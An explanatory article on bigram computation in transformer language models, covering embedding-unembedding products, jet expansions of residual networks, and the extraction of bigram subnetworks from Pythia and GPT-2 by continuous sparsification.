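# Bigram Subnetworks and Bigram Computation Inside Deep Language Models

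## Bigram predictions and the routes a transformer could use to make them

A bigram subnetwork is a small subset of a trained language model's weights that predicts each next word from the current word alone when all the other weights are set to zero. Studying these subnetworks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's weights and internal activity which computations produce its output. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) reported extracting such subnetworks from fully trained models of up to about a billion parameters. This is a little surprising because modern language models draw on long stretches of preceding text, and it isn't obvious that such a simple computation would survive inside them, or matter if it did.

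### Predicting from one token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the training loss adds up the errors at all positions, so output *k* learns to predict token *k*+1 from tokens 1 to *k* (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025).

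A bigram model does the same job with much less. It uses only the current token, and it needs no neural network, since counting is enough: the probability of a next token is the number of times the pair occurred divided by the number of times the current token occurred. Suppose "New" turns up 100 times in a corpus, with these continuations:

| Next token | Count | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
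|---|---|---|---|
| York | 60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Zealand | 25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ideas | 15 | 0.15 | 1.90 |

The last column gives the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over a text, which is 0.94 nats for these hundred cases. A model that gave each continuation a probability of one third would score 1.10. The 0.94 figure equals the entropy of the counts, so no model whose only input is "New" can score lower here. A model that also uses the earlier words in the sentence can score far lower, because they often show whether a city or a country comes next.

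The full table for a real vocabulary is enormous. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) built one with the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. The table has about 2.5 billion cells, but their corpus of educational web text contained only about 130 million distinct pairs, so roughly 95% of the cells were empty. About three quarters of the observed pairs occurred five times or fewer, and dropping these left about 33 million. The claim that a neural network "matches bigram statistics" is therefore well defined only for the more common pairs.

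The same study gives a rough idea of how much information about the next token the current token leaves out. Barkeshli and his co-authors trained small transformers on text sampled from their bigram model and on the natural text behind it, then extrapolated the loss curves to estimate the entropy of each. They got 5.40 for the bigram text and 3.18 for natural language. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the gap is a ninefold difference in the typical probability of the correct next token.

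### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, starts by looking up the current token in an embedding matrix, which turns the token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Each layer then adds something to the stream, first from an attention part and then from a feed-forward part, or MLP. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

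$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

After the last layer, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then converts it into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers act on each position separately. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at a position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out that an MLP layer cannot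 carry information from one token's stream to another's. So if no attention head has added anything at the position of "New", the MLP layers' output there depends only on "New" (and on its position, in models that add position information to the embedding).

### The direct path and the current-token paths

Because every layer adds to the stream, one can write the output of a shallow network as a sum over routes from input to output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with the degenerate case of a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds a token and unembeds it straight away. With $t$ for the current token, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix,

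$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t$$

The product $W_U W_E$ has one entry for every pair of tokens, like the bigram table. Nothing else can influence the prediction, so the best such a model can do is approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. It can only approximate them because the two matrices hold far fewer values than the table. With vectors of 768 numbers, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the matrices hold about 77 million values between them, while the table has 2.5 billion cells.

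Now add one attention layer and, for the moment, no MLP. Multiplying out gives, for the token $t_i$ at position $i$,

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that a head gives to position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is that head's matrix. The zero-layer model reappears intact as the first term. This is the direct path, from embedding to unembedding with no layer in between. The other terms bring in earlier tokens. A second attention layer lengthens the sum without disturbing the first term: Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out a simplified case with one head per layer and get the direct path, one path through each head alone, and one through both in turn.

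MLP layers spoil the neatness. Take a single block with embedding $e$, attention output $a$ and MLP function $m$, and ignore layer normalisation:

$$\text{logits} = W_U e + W_U a + W_U\, m(e + a)$$

If $a$ is zero, this leaves $W_U e + W_U m(e)$. Both terms depend on the current token alone, but only the first is the direct path. The second runs through the MLP, so it can compute functions that a product of two matrices cannot. A deep model may therefore have a good bigram table that inspecting $W_U W_E$ would miss, because most of it is in the MLP term. The direct path by itself does turn out to be a poor bigram model.

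If $a$ is not zero, the last term can't be split into a part for $e$ and a part for $a$, since for a non-linear function $m(e+a)$ does not equal $m(e) + m(a)$. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a generalisation of the Taylor series that rewrites the network as a sum of paths plus a remainder that need not shrink to zero. The paper defines a bigram path as any path that skips attention. A network of $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, since a path can go through or round each block. A twelve-layer network with an attention block and an MLP block in each layer has about 16.8 million paths, of which 4,096 skip attention.

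Skipping attention does not exactly separate bigram paths from the others. A head may attend mostly to its own position, and Elhage et al. show one that switches between the current token and the previous one. Such heads carry information about the current token to the extent that they attend to it, which depends partly on the other tokens in the text. Paths that skip attention also depend on context through layer normalisation, which rescales the stream by a factor that depends on everything in it, including context. The path sum is a sound guide to where bigram computation could be, but it does not divide a real model's output into a bigram part and the rest.

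### Why a deep model might keep bigram computation

Elhage et al. observe that the term $W_U W_E$ occurs in the expanded equations of every transformer, however deep. This algebra shows only that the route exists. They suggest more tentatively that in larger models the term represents "a kind of 'residual'" rather than exact bigram statistics, because other parts of the model predict some of those statistics. It "seems to often help" with pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". In that work they analyzed attention-only models with at most two layers, so their account of what the route carries is a conjecture for deep models with MLP layers.

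To reproduce the counts in the "New" table, the total score for "York" must exceed that for "ideas" by 1.39, and the score for "Zealand" must exceed it by 0.51. If an MLP path has learned a general rule that place names follow "New" and adds 0.5 to both names, the direct path has to supply only the remaining 0.89 for "York" and 0.01 for "Zealand". Someone who read only the direct path would conclude that the model gives "Zealand" and "ideas" almost the same probability, about 23% each, even though the full model reproduces the counts exactly.

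Training supplies another reason to expect something of the kind. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient that training applies to a token's embedding into a direct part, a part that arrives through attention and a part that arrives through the MLP layers. The direct part comes straight from the prediction errors at the positions where the token occurs. Leaving out layer normalisation, and summing over the $N$ occurrences of a token, it is

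$$N\, W_U^{\top}(\bar p - b)$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's average prediction after that token and $b$ is the distribution of the tokens that really follow it. But $b$ is just the token's row in the bigram table. At the start of training, when $\bar p$ is nearly uniform, the direct part pushes the embedding of "New" towards "York", "Zealand" and "ideas" in proportion to their counts. According to the same analysis, which concerns models that start from small weights, the MLP part at first carries that same signal.

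This explains why bigram computation would form early in training, but it is less clear why it should last. The direct push fades once the average prediction matches the counts. A model that uses context well will also match them on average, so this term doesn't push the model to remove its bigram computation, though other terms might. Elhage et al. note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. A deep model could write a bigram guess in an early layer and cancel it in a later one, or reuse the same weights for something more refined.

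### Comparing a model with a bigram table

Chang and Bergen use the bigram surprisal correlation to assess whether a model, or part of one, makes bigram predictions. They run the model over many tokens of text, record the surprisal of each actual next token, look up the same token's surprisal in a bigram model, and compute Pearson's *r* between the two lists. They prefer this measure to cross-entropy because it is easier to compare across models and takes little computation when the bigram surprisals are already stored. They report that the two measures show similar patterns.

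Pearson's *r* ignores scale, however. If a model's surprisals are all double the bigram model's, *r* is still 1. In the "New" example, doubling gives surprisals of 1.02, 2.77 and 3.79 nats, which correspond to probabilities of 0.36, 0.06 and 0.02. These add up to less than 0.45, so a model could place more than half of its probability on tokens that never follow "New", at twice the cross-entropy, and still correlate perfectly with the bigram model. Adding a constant to every surprisal also leaves *r* unchanged. A high *r* therefore shows that two models assign high and low surprisal to the same tokens, but not that their probabilities agree. This limitation applies in full when *r* is the only evidence. It matters less for Chang and Bergen's subnetworks, because the search that produces them minimises cross-entropy against the bigram distribution, which penalises errors of scale.

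The correlation with bigram predictions is also high for ordinary, complete models, presumably because rare words are hard for almost any predictor and the second half of a fixed phrase is easy. In Pythia, a family of openly released models for research, Chang and Bergen measured an *r* of 0.737 for the complete model with 70 million parameters and 0.632 for the one with a billion. The GPT-2 models they tested lay between 0.582 and 0.624, except for a retrained copy of the smallest, at 0.680. Since none of these is a bigram model, an extracted part's *r* means little unless it is higher than figures like these.

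Three questions remain about bigram computation in a trained deep model. The first is whether the model's weights contain current-token routes that give roughly the right next-token scores. The second is whether the computation is separable, meaning that some subset of the weights makes bigram predictions on its own. Chang and Bergen call this sufficiency, and distinguish it from necessity, which requires that removing the subset from the full model also removes the behaviour. The third is how much of the full model's output the computation explains when the model has a whole text as context. Answering one question does not settle the next. Chang and Bergen firmly conclude that the computation is separable, but they decline to claim that the intact model makes bigram predictions somewhere in its early layers on the way to its final predictions.

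## Reading bigrams from the weights without running text

Multiplying a trained model's unembedding matrix by its embedding matrix is the way to look for bigram computation that takes the least compute, since it requires no text and no run of the model. Each column of the product $W_U W_E$ belongs to one current token and holds a score for every possible next token. Applying softmax to the column for "New" gives a distribution to compare with the counts of "York", "Zealand" and "ideas" after "New". But in a deep model the product makes a poor bigram table, for reasons that differ from model to model.

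### When one matrix does both jobs

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it has no separate unembedding matrix and reuses the transpose of the embedding matrix. The product is then $W_E^\top W_E$, and the score for a next token $b$ after a current token $a$ is the dot product of their embedding vectors:

$$\text{score}(b \mid a) = e_b \cdot e_a$$

A dot product has the same value in either order, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although the first pair is common and the second is rare. Softmax works on each column separately, so the two probabilities can differ, but only because the columns' other entries differ. The final layer normalisation weakens the symmetry slightly. It rescales each current token's vector and adds a fixed amount to each next token's score, which lets the model favour common words everywhere. These changes do little to distinguish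 the two orders of a particular pair, so such a matrix can represent that two words tend to occur together, but hardly which comes first.

The diagonal of the product is a bigger problem. A token's score after itself is the squared length of its own vector, which would be the highest score in every column if all vectors had the same length. The lengths in GPT-2 vary, but informal checks of the released weights show that in the smallest model nearly every token's top score is still for itself. The product works almost as an autoencoder, a network that returns its own input. The exceptions are tokens whose vectors are nearly parallel to a longer one. For example, if two vectors have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the token with the shorter vector has a score of 5.4 for the other token and only 4 for itself. For this reason, some tokens that begin with a space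 have a higher score for the same word without the space than for themselves. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so the top-scoring token is nearly always wrong as a next-token prediction.

GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, fails differently. In the version with 125 million parameters, the embedding vectors have an average length of about 11.4, and their mean alone has a length of about 11. The part that distinguishes one token from another is only about 3 long. Writing each vector as the common part $c$ plus its own part $d$ gives

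$$e_b \cdot e_a = c \cdot c + c \cdot d_a + c \cdot d_b + d_a \cdot d_b$$

The first two terms are the same for every next token, so softmax cancels them. The third term depends only on the next token, and because $c$ is so long, this term can easily outweigh the fourth, the only one that depends on both the current and the next token. When it does, the top prediction is the token with the longest vector, whatever the current token is.

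### The embeddings as a bigram model

Chang and Bergen tested the direct path in three models. They kept the embedding, unembedding and layer-normalisation parameters and set all other weights to zero, so the attention and MLP layers added nothing to the residual stream. The table gives the bigram surprisal correlation for each reduced model and for the complete model.

| Model | Embeddings only (*r*) | Complete model (*r*) |
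|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The GPT-2 embeddings do as well as the complete model, which is odd if, like the original's, they mostly predict repetition. This may be partly because adding a constant to every surprisal doesn't change *r*. Suppose the embeddings assigned 90% of the probability after each token to a repeat of that token and divided the other 10% among the real continuations in the right proportions. Each continuation's surprisal would be 2.3 nats too high, but *r* would be the same. Word frequency probably explains much of the rest, as it does for complete models. A very bad bigram model could therefore still score 0.680.

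Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so symmetry cannot explain its result. The direct path may leave out what other paths supply, because training evaluates only the sum of all paths. It may also be unable to carry much of the bigram table. Elhage and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that either the embedding or the unembedding uses, but not both. Information that the embedding puts in a direction the unembedding does not read cannot reach the output until some layer moves it. They also warn that the unembedding, despite its name, should not be the inverse of the embedding. An inverse would return the current token, which is roughly what GPT-2's product does.

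Chang and Bergen conclude that the embeddings do not recreate the bigram structure of a model without layers, and that high bigram correlations also require weights from inside the layers. A learned linear map between the embedding and unembedding matrices does much better in all three models, so the embeddings contain much of the bigram information, but not in a form the unembedding can use directly.

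### Splitting a non-linear layer into parts

Reading the MLP layers from the weights means dealing with a non-linear function of a sum. Chen and colleagues do this with jets. The jet of order $k$ of a function $f$ at a centre $x$ is its Taylor polynomial up to degree $k$, evaluated at some other point $y$:

$$J^k f(x)(y) = f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x)\,(y-x)^{\otimes j}$$

Here $D^j f$ is the $j$-th derivative. At order zero only $f(x)$ is left, and $y$ drops out.

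Now suppose that $y$ is a sum of parts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, such as the outputs of different layers. Choose non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to one. Then $f(y)$ equals $\sum_i w_i f(y)$, since this merely cuts $f(y)$ into fractions of itself. Expanding each fraction around a different part gives

$$f(x_1 + \dots + x_N) = \sum_i w_i\, J^k f(x_i)(y) + \text{remainder}$$

Each term on the right is now centred on one part. The remainder is the polynomials' approximation error, and its size depends on how far each centre is from the full sum. With two parts, the distance from the first part to the sum is the length of the second, which may not be small.

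*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, applies the expansion to ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the input is the sum of two parts, 3 and 1, ReLU returns 4. An order-one expansion around either part also gives 4, as 3 + 1 or 1 + 3. Order-zero expansions around the two parts give 3 and 1, and no weighted average of those can reach 4. The paper proves that order one is exact for any residual network whose only non-linear function is ReLU, provided the averaging weights vary with the input. The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, because they also use attention and layer normalisation.

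### The two-block case

The smallest transformer worth expanding has one attention block followed by one MLP block. As before, let $e$ be the embedding, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP function. Let $D$ stand for the final layer normalisation and unembedding together. Then

$$\text{logits} = D\big(e + a + m(e+a)\big)$$

There are two sums inside non-linear functions here, one inside the other, and the method opens them in turn.

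The inner step expands $m(e+a)$ around $e$ and around $a$. At order zero, this gives $w_1 m(e) + w_2 m(a)$ plus a remainder. The expansion separates the MLP's response to the embedding from its response to the attention output, although the real MLP receives only the sum $e+a$.

The outer step does the same to $D$, whose input now has four parts: $e$, $a$, $w_1 m(e)$ and $w_2 m(a)$. Using each as a centre gives four paths from input to output:

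| Path | Order-zero term, before its weight | Tokens it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither block | $D(e)$ | current |
| Attention only | $D(a)$ | current and earlier |
| MLP only | $D(w_1 m(e))$ | current |
| Attention, then MLP | $D(w_2 m(a))$ | current and earlier |

The logits equal the weighted sum of these four terms plus a remainder that contains the errors from both steps. The first and third rows are the current-token paths. To get a bigram table from them, one feeds in each token in the vocabulary and records the scores, ignoring position embeddings as Chen and colleagues do. This requires no text because each path depends on only one token, so the vocabulary covers every possible input.

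An order-zero expansion ignores the relative lengths of the vectors from the two paths. Layer normalisation removes the overall scale of its input, so $D(w_1 m(e))$ equals $D(m(e))$ whatever the length of $m(e)$. The intact model normalises the sum, so $m(e)$ largely determines the result if it is ten times as long as $e$. In an order-zero expansion with equal weights, the two paths count equally. Even if attention contributed nothing, the resulting table would differ from the model's own bigram scores.

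Raising the order would reduce some of the error, but it brings context back in. At order one, the inner term centred on $e$ is

$$m(e) + Dm(e)\,a$$

where $Dm(e)$ is the derivative of the MLP function at $e$. The second part contains the attention output, which depends on earlier tokens. In the expansion as defined, then, only order zero gives a path that depends on the current token alone.

### Bigram tables from OLMo and Llama

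In their case studies, Chen and colleagues use only the direct path and the paths through one MLP layer. A 32-layer model has 33 such paths, out of about 4.3 billion that skip attention. This selection excludes every path on which one MLP layer processes another's output, for example when a later layer refines what the first MLP layer computed from the token. The direct path (order zero) is $D(e)$, the embedding-unembedding product with layer normalisation, which scored between 0.305 and 0.680 in Chang and Bergen's test. That test used Pythia and GPT-2 rather than the models in the case studies, but the low scores are a reason for caution.

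The first study follows OLMo 7B, an open language model with published checkpoints, over 555,000 training steps and about 2.5 trillion tokens. At the start, the ten highest-scoring pairs result from the random initial weights, such as "ICU" followed by "irling". By step 100,000, the list includes "at least" and "its own", along with leftover pairs like "VENT thanks". The list is fairly stable from about step 200,000, and at the end it contains "its own", "their own", "make sure", "at least" and "more than".

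The scores of individual pairs change differently during training. The random pairs lose their high scores early and never regain them. The score for "at least" rises very high and then falls. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has by then been trained on more of the words that can follow "at". The score for the HTML code for an ampersand, whose first piece is almost always followed by the same piece, rises gradually and levels off. The score for "make sure" rises most slowly and is still rising when training ends.

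Chen and colleagues also took the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs at the final step and counted how many were already in the top 1,000 at each earlier checkpoint. This share keeps growing long after step 50,000, when the training loss has nearly stopped improving. They read this as continued learning of useful bigrams. However, overlap with the final table must reach 100% at the final step, so any table that changes slowly would show a similar rise, whether or not the changes were improvements. Their other measure is better evidence. It is the total probability that the model's table gives to the 1,000 most common pairs in a real corpus, and it also increases over training. This measure needs a corpus, both for the list of pairs and for the single-token frequencies that turn the table's conditional probabilities into joint ones.

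The second study compares Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, with two versions that Meta trained further on code. Many of the top pairs in all three are pieces of one word, such as "system" and "atically" or "trust" and "ees", where the second piece is easy to predict from the first. The general code model's list also includes "get" and "ters", and the Python version's includes `**` and `kwargs`, a standard way of naming optional arguments. These additions are plausible, but the published lists show only about every fiftieth pair of the top 1,000, so a pair that appears in one column and not in another may only have moved by a few ranks.

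The third study concerns toxic language. Meta fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with human feedback to make a safer assistant, Llama-2-7B-chat. On the benchmark ToxiGen, this fine-tuning cut the toxicity score from 21.25 to 0. Chen and colleagues chose a list of toxic keywords and added up the bigram probabilities of their combinations. The total fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. On the hardest prompts from a second benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original model. They conclude that fine-tuning hid the toxic knowledge without removing it.

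The prompt results support that conclusion more directly than the bigram mass does. A table that depends on one token cannot show changes in how the model uses context, and a chat model's refusals depend heavily on context. One would expect nearly constant bigram mass if fine-tuning only hid the knowledge, but also if it removed whatever part of the knowledge lay in the context-dependent paths. The bigram mass figures are also uncertain. In *Jet Expansions*, the slides for their conference talk, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give 0.102 and 0.093 for the same two models, a fall of 9%. These values are about three times those in both versions of the paper. They do not explain the difference, and the benchmark scores beside these numbers are unchanged.

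### How much the remainder can hide

Jet expansions appear to match the models' outputs closely. Chen and colleagues compared the expansions' logits with those of GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B over 100 sentences and found average cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 1. In one example with GPT-Neo, the similarity was 0.993, and the expansion and the model had the same top token at every position.

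Those figures come from a different use of the method, called the jet lens, and do not apply to the bigram tables. The jet lens's centres are the vectors that the layers produced while processing a whole sentence, so they already contain all of the context. In some tests, an optimiser also chose the weights separately for each input to make the remainder small, whereas the bigram tables use equal weights throughout.

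Cosine similarity is a lenient measure of how well an expansion matches the model's logits. With a vocabulary of two tokens, if the model's logits are 10 and 12 and the expansion's are 12 and 10, the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though the expansion picks the wrong token. Adding a constant to every logit can also push the cosine similarity towards 1 without changing the probabilities.

According to the 2026 paper, the remainder can be large for bigram tables, and "this is fully expected". An intact model does far more than predict from one token, and any use of earlier tokens that the table omits goes into the remainder. No choice of order changes this, because a higher order improves the polynomial around each centre but does not add the missing centres. Even an expansion that includes every path need not converge, because the model fixes the distances between the centres and the full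 sum. In a network without non-linear functions, however, the remainder is zero from order one upwards. Chen and colleagues say the expansion is meant to rewrite the computation rather than approximate it.

The paths and the remainder add up to the model's exact output for any choice of paths, because the remainder is defined as the difference. The same would be true of a table filled with random scores, so the exact sum is no evidence that the table is right. The remainder may also contain a correction that cancels a table entry. Sensible pairs at the top of the list are some evidence, but the top 1,000 are a tiny and favourable sample of a table with billions of cells. Checking the rest of the table would require comparing it with real bigram frequencies, as Chang and Bergen did for the embeddings.

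Deleting layers provides the best evidence that the intact models use what the tables describe. Chen and colleagues read off which endings the path through each MLP layer promotes, then deleted that layer from the complete model and measured the change in the ending's logit. In OLMo 7B, the path through MLP 9 promotes the "'t" of words like "don't", and deleting the layer lowers that logit by 9.73. The path through MLP 3 promotes "-ing", but deleting that layer lowers the logit by only 0.58. The logit fell in all the cases they list. Deleting a whole MLP layer changes many logits at once, so these drops would be stronger evidence if they were compared with the changes for unrelated tokens. In Llama-2-7B, MLPs 6 and 18 both promote "-ing", with drops of 14.61 and 9.69, so even a correct reading of one path can give only part of a model's preference for a pair.

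## Extracting a bigram subnetwork from a trained model

Chang and Bergen look for a separable bigram predictor in a trained model by training a mask, a set of values that determines which weights are kept and which are set to zero. The weights stay frozen, so the ones that are kept have the same values as in the trained model.

Each weight can be kept or deleted, so Pythia 1B, with about 805 million weights in its attention and MLP layers, has 2 to the power of 805 million subsets, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent cannot search them directly either, because going from "keep" to "delete" is a jump with no gradient to follow. Chang and Bergen use continuous sparsification, which replaces the jump with a smooth transition and makes that transition steeper as the search goes on.

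### A mask that hardens during training

Each weight gets its own trainable number $m$. The masked model uses the weight multiplied by

$$\sigma(\beta m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta m}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At $m = 0$ it gives 0.5, which halves the weight. The sharpness $\beta$ is the same for every weight. When $\beta$ is small, the mask value changes gradually with $m$. When $\beta$ is very large, almost any positive $m$ gives 1 and almost any negative $m$ gives 0, so each weight is either kept or removed, which is how the search is meant to end.

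Chang and Bergen start every $m$ at 0 and increase $\beta$ by a factor of 1.001 at each training step. (They describe this as dividing the sigmoid's temperature, which is $1/\beta$, by 1.001.) The factor compounds to about 148 after 5,000 steps and about 22,000 after 10,000. If two weights had $m$ fixed at 0.02 and −0.02, their mask values would separate like this:

| Step | Sharpness β | Mask value, *m* = 0.02 | Mask value, *m* = −0.02 |
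|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 0.537 | 0.463 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 0.748 | 0.252 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 0.951 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 21,900 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Sharpening also makes early decisions hard to reverse. The slope of the mask value with respect to $m$ is $\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. At step 5,000, the slope is about 32 for a weight with $m = 0.005$, which is still undecided, but only 0.09 for a weight with $m = 0.05$. A gradient that could easily flip the undecided weight would hardly affect the other one.

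### From compressing networks to examining them

*Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) introduced the method as a way to make image classifiers smaller. The method learns a mask without using randomness. Other methods that learned a mask drew a random one at every pass through the network, which made the gradients noisy and meant that the mask in the finished network could behave differently from those in training. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, continuous sparsification could remove 94.4% of the weights and stay within 2% of the full network's accuracy, compared with 13.6% for a random-mask method and 80% for simply deleting the smallest weights.

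Most of these experiments trained the weights together with the mask. This helps with compression, because the remaining weights can adjust to the loss of the others, but it is unsuitable for finding out what a trained model already contains, because the weights could learn the behaviour during mask training. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) froze the weights and trained only the mask.

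They also trained the mask on a different task from the one the network had learned. For example, they trained BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, to pick the odd one out of four sentences. In one version, three sentences had a singular subject with a singular verb and the fourth broke that rule. They then trained a mask to find weights that detect whether the subject is singular, regardless of the verb. Extracting a bigram subnetwork from a language model takes the same approach with a much broader target, since every token in the vocabulary has a bigram distribution.

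*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) implements the procedure in a software library, and Chang and Bergen built on that code. The paper defines a "subnetwork" as any subset of a model's weights or neurons, and a "circuit" as a part of the model that performs some high-level function. Chang and Bergen prefer "subnetwork" for their results because the weights they find need not belong to particular attention heads and layers that carry out identifiable intermediate steps. The method is still developing. For example, *Continuous Sparsification via Minimizing Movement* (Pham, Jacobs and colleagues) adds a penalty on how the connections within a layer shift during training.

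Training a mask over frozen weights is itself a form of training, because it chooses among millions of weights, and it can produce an ability the original network lacked. Savarese and colleagues also trained masks over a small image network with frozen random weights, and some of the resulting subnetworks reached about 75% accuracy on a ten-class task with a quarter of the weights or fewer. Chang and Bergen therefore ran controls with random weights.

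### The bigram target and the loss

The target at each position is the current token's row in a bigram table. Chang and Bergen trained and evaluated their subnetworks on English text from OSCAR, a large collection of web pages. Anyone repeating the work needs a separate table for each tokenizer, because GPT-2 and Pythia divide text into tokens differently.

If $a$ is the current token, $P(b \mid a)$ the bigram probability of a next token $b$, and $Q_M(b \mid x)$ the probability that the masked model gives to $b$ after the text $x$, the cross-entropy at one position is

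$$-\sum_b P(b \mid a)\, \log Q_M(b \mid x)$$

The masked model has to match the whole row of bigram probabilities, whereas ordinary language-model training uses only the token that came next. In the "New" example, a masked model that gave "York", "Zealand" and "ideas" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a cross-entropy of 0.96 nats, and the minimum is 0.94.

The masked model still receives sequences of 128 tokens and can use all of them, but the target depends only on the current token. After "New", for example, the target is the same in an article about American football as in one about sheep farming. If the model's prediction varies with the earlier text, some of those predictions must be wrong, which raises its average cross-entropy above the minimum. Minimizing the loss therefore tends to produce masks that remove the influence of earlier tokens, without any explicit rule against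 attention.

Pairs that never occur in the corpus have a target probability of zero, so their terms drop out of the training loss. They also have infinite surprisal, so computing the bigram surprisal correlation requires either smoothed counts or text that contains only counted pairs. Both the loss and the correlation are averages over running text, so common tokens dominate them. A subnetwork could have poor rows for thousands of rare tokens and still do well on both.

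The full loss adds a penalty for keeping weights:

$$\text{Loss}(M, x) = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\, Q_M(x)\big) + \lambda\, \frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $\lVert M \rVert_1$ is the sum of its values and $|M|$ is the number of its entries, so the fraction is the average mask value. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a weight.

### Running the search

The procedure for one model and one value of $\lambda$ is:

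1. Load the trained model and freeze all of its parameters.
2. Attach a trainable number, starting at 0, to each weight in the attention and MLP layers. Leave the embedding, unembedding and layer-normalisation parameters unmasked.
3. At each step, run the masked model on 32 sequences of 128 tokens, compute the loss, update the trainable numbers with a learning rate of 0.00005 and multiply the sharpness by 1.001.
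4. Stop when the number of mask values between 0.1 and 0.9 is less than 1% of the number above 0.9.
5. Look through the record of the cross-entropy for a sudden rise of 0.25, or of 25%. If the loss did not recover from it at least 100 steps before the end, repeat the search.
6. Turn the mask into zeros and ones.

Chang and Bergen ran the search with $\lambda$ set to 0, 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. Each search usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps, or roughly 20 to 41 million tokens, and ran for four to twelve hours on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. Running all eight values on each of eight models takes 64 searches, or about 256 to 768 hours on one GPU. They report that other settings led to subnetworks with a similar loss.

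Under the stopping rule, rounding the mask to zeros and ones changes the size of the subnetwork by less than 1%. In the Pythia 1B subnetwork analysed most closely, which has about 1.38 million active parameters, fewer than 13,800 of the 805 million mask values could remain unsettled between zero and one at the end of training.

The sharpening has to go so far because the learning rate is low. Adam, the optimiser Lepori and colleagues used, changes each trainable number by at most roughly the learning rate per step. If Chang and Bergen used Adam too, few of their trainable numbers can have moved by much more than 0.25 in 5,000 steps. Without sharpening, the mask values would then lie between about 0.44 and 0.56, and the model would still use roughly half of every weight.

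Chang and Bergen (2025), in *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, released the finished mask for Pythia 160M, so readers who only want the result can skip the search. The file contains a one or a zero for every masked weight and comes with code that loads the mask into the model.

### What λ costs and how to choose it

At the start of a search the average mask value is 0.5, so with $\lambda = 100$ the penalty is 50. By comparison, the cross-entropy is 10.8 nats for a model that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. But the pressure to remove any one weight is small, because in Pythia 1B removing it lowers the penalty by only 100 divided by 805 million, or about a ten-millionth of a nat. By the end, when only 0.17% of the weights remain, the penalty has fallen to 0.17.

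The penalty for keeping a million weights is equivalent to 0.12 nats of cross-entropy. An ideal solution would keep a group of a million weights only if deleting it raised the cross-entropy by at least that much. A gradient search only approximates this, since it follows local slopes and cannot compare whole groups.

For their detailed analyses, Chang and Bergen chose one subnetwork per model. They took the highest $\lambda$ whose bigram surprisal correlation was still within 0.04 of the correlation at $\lambda = 0$. In Pythia 1B, the correlation without a penalty was *r* = 0.987, so the cut-off was 0.947, and $\lambda = 100$ qualified with 0.959. They therefore used $\lambda = 10$ for the three smaller models and $\lambda = 100$ for the two larger ones.

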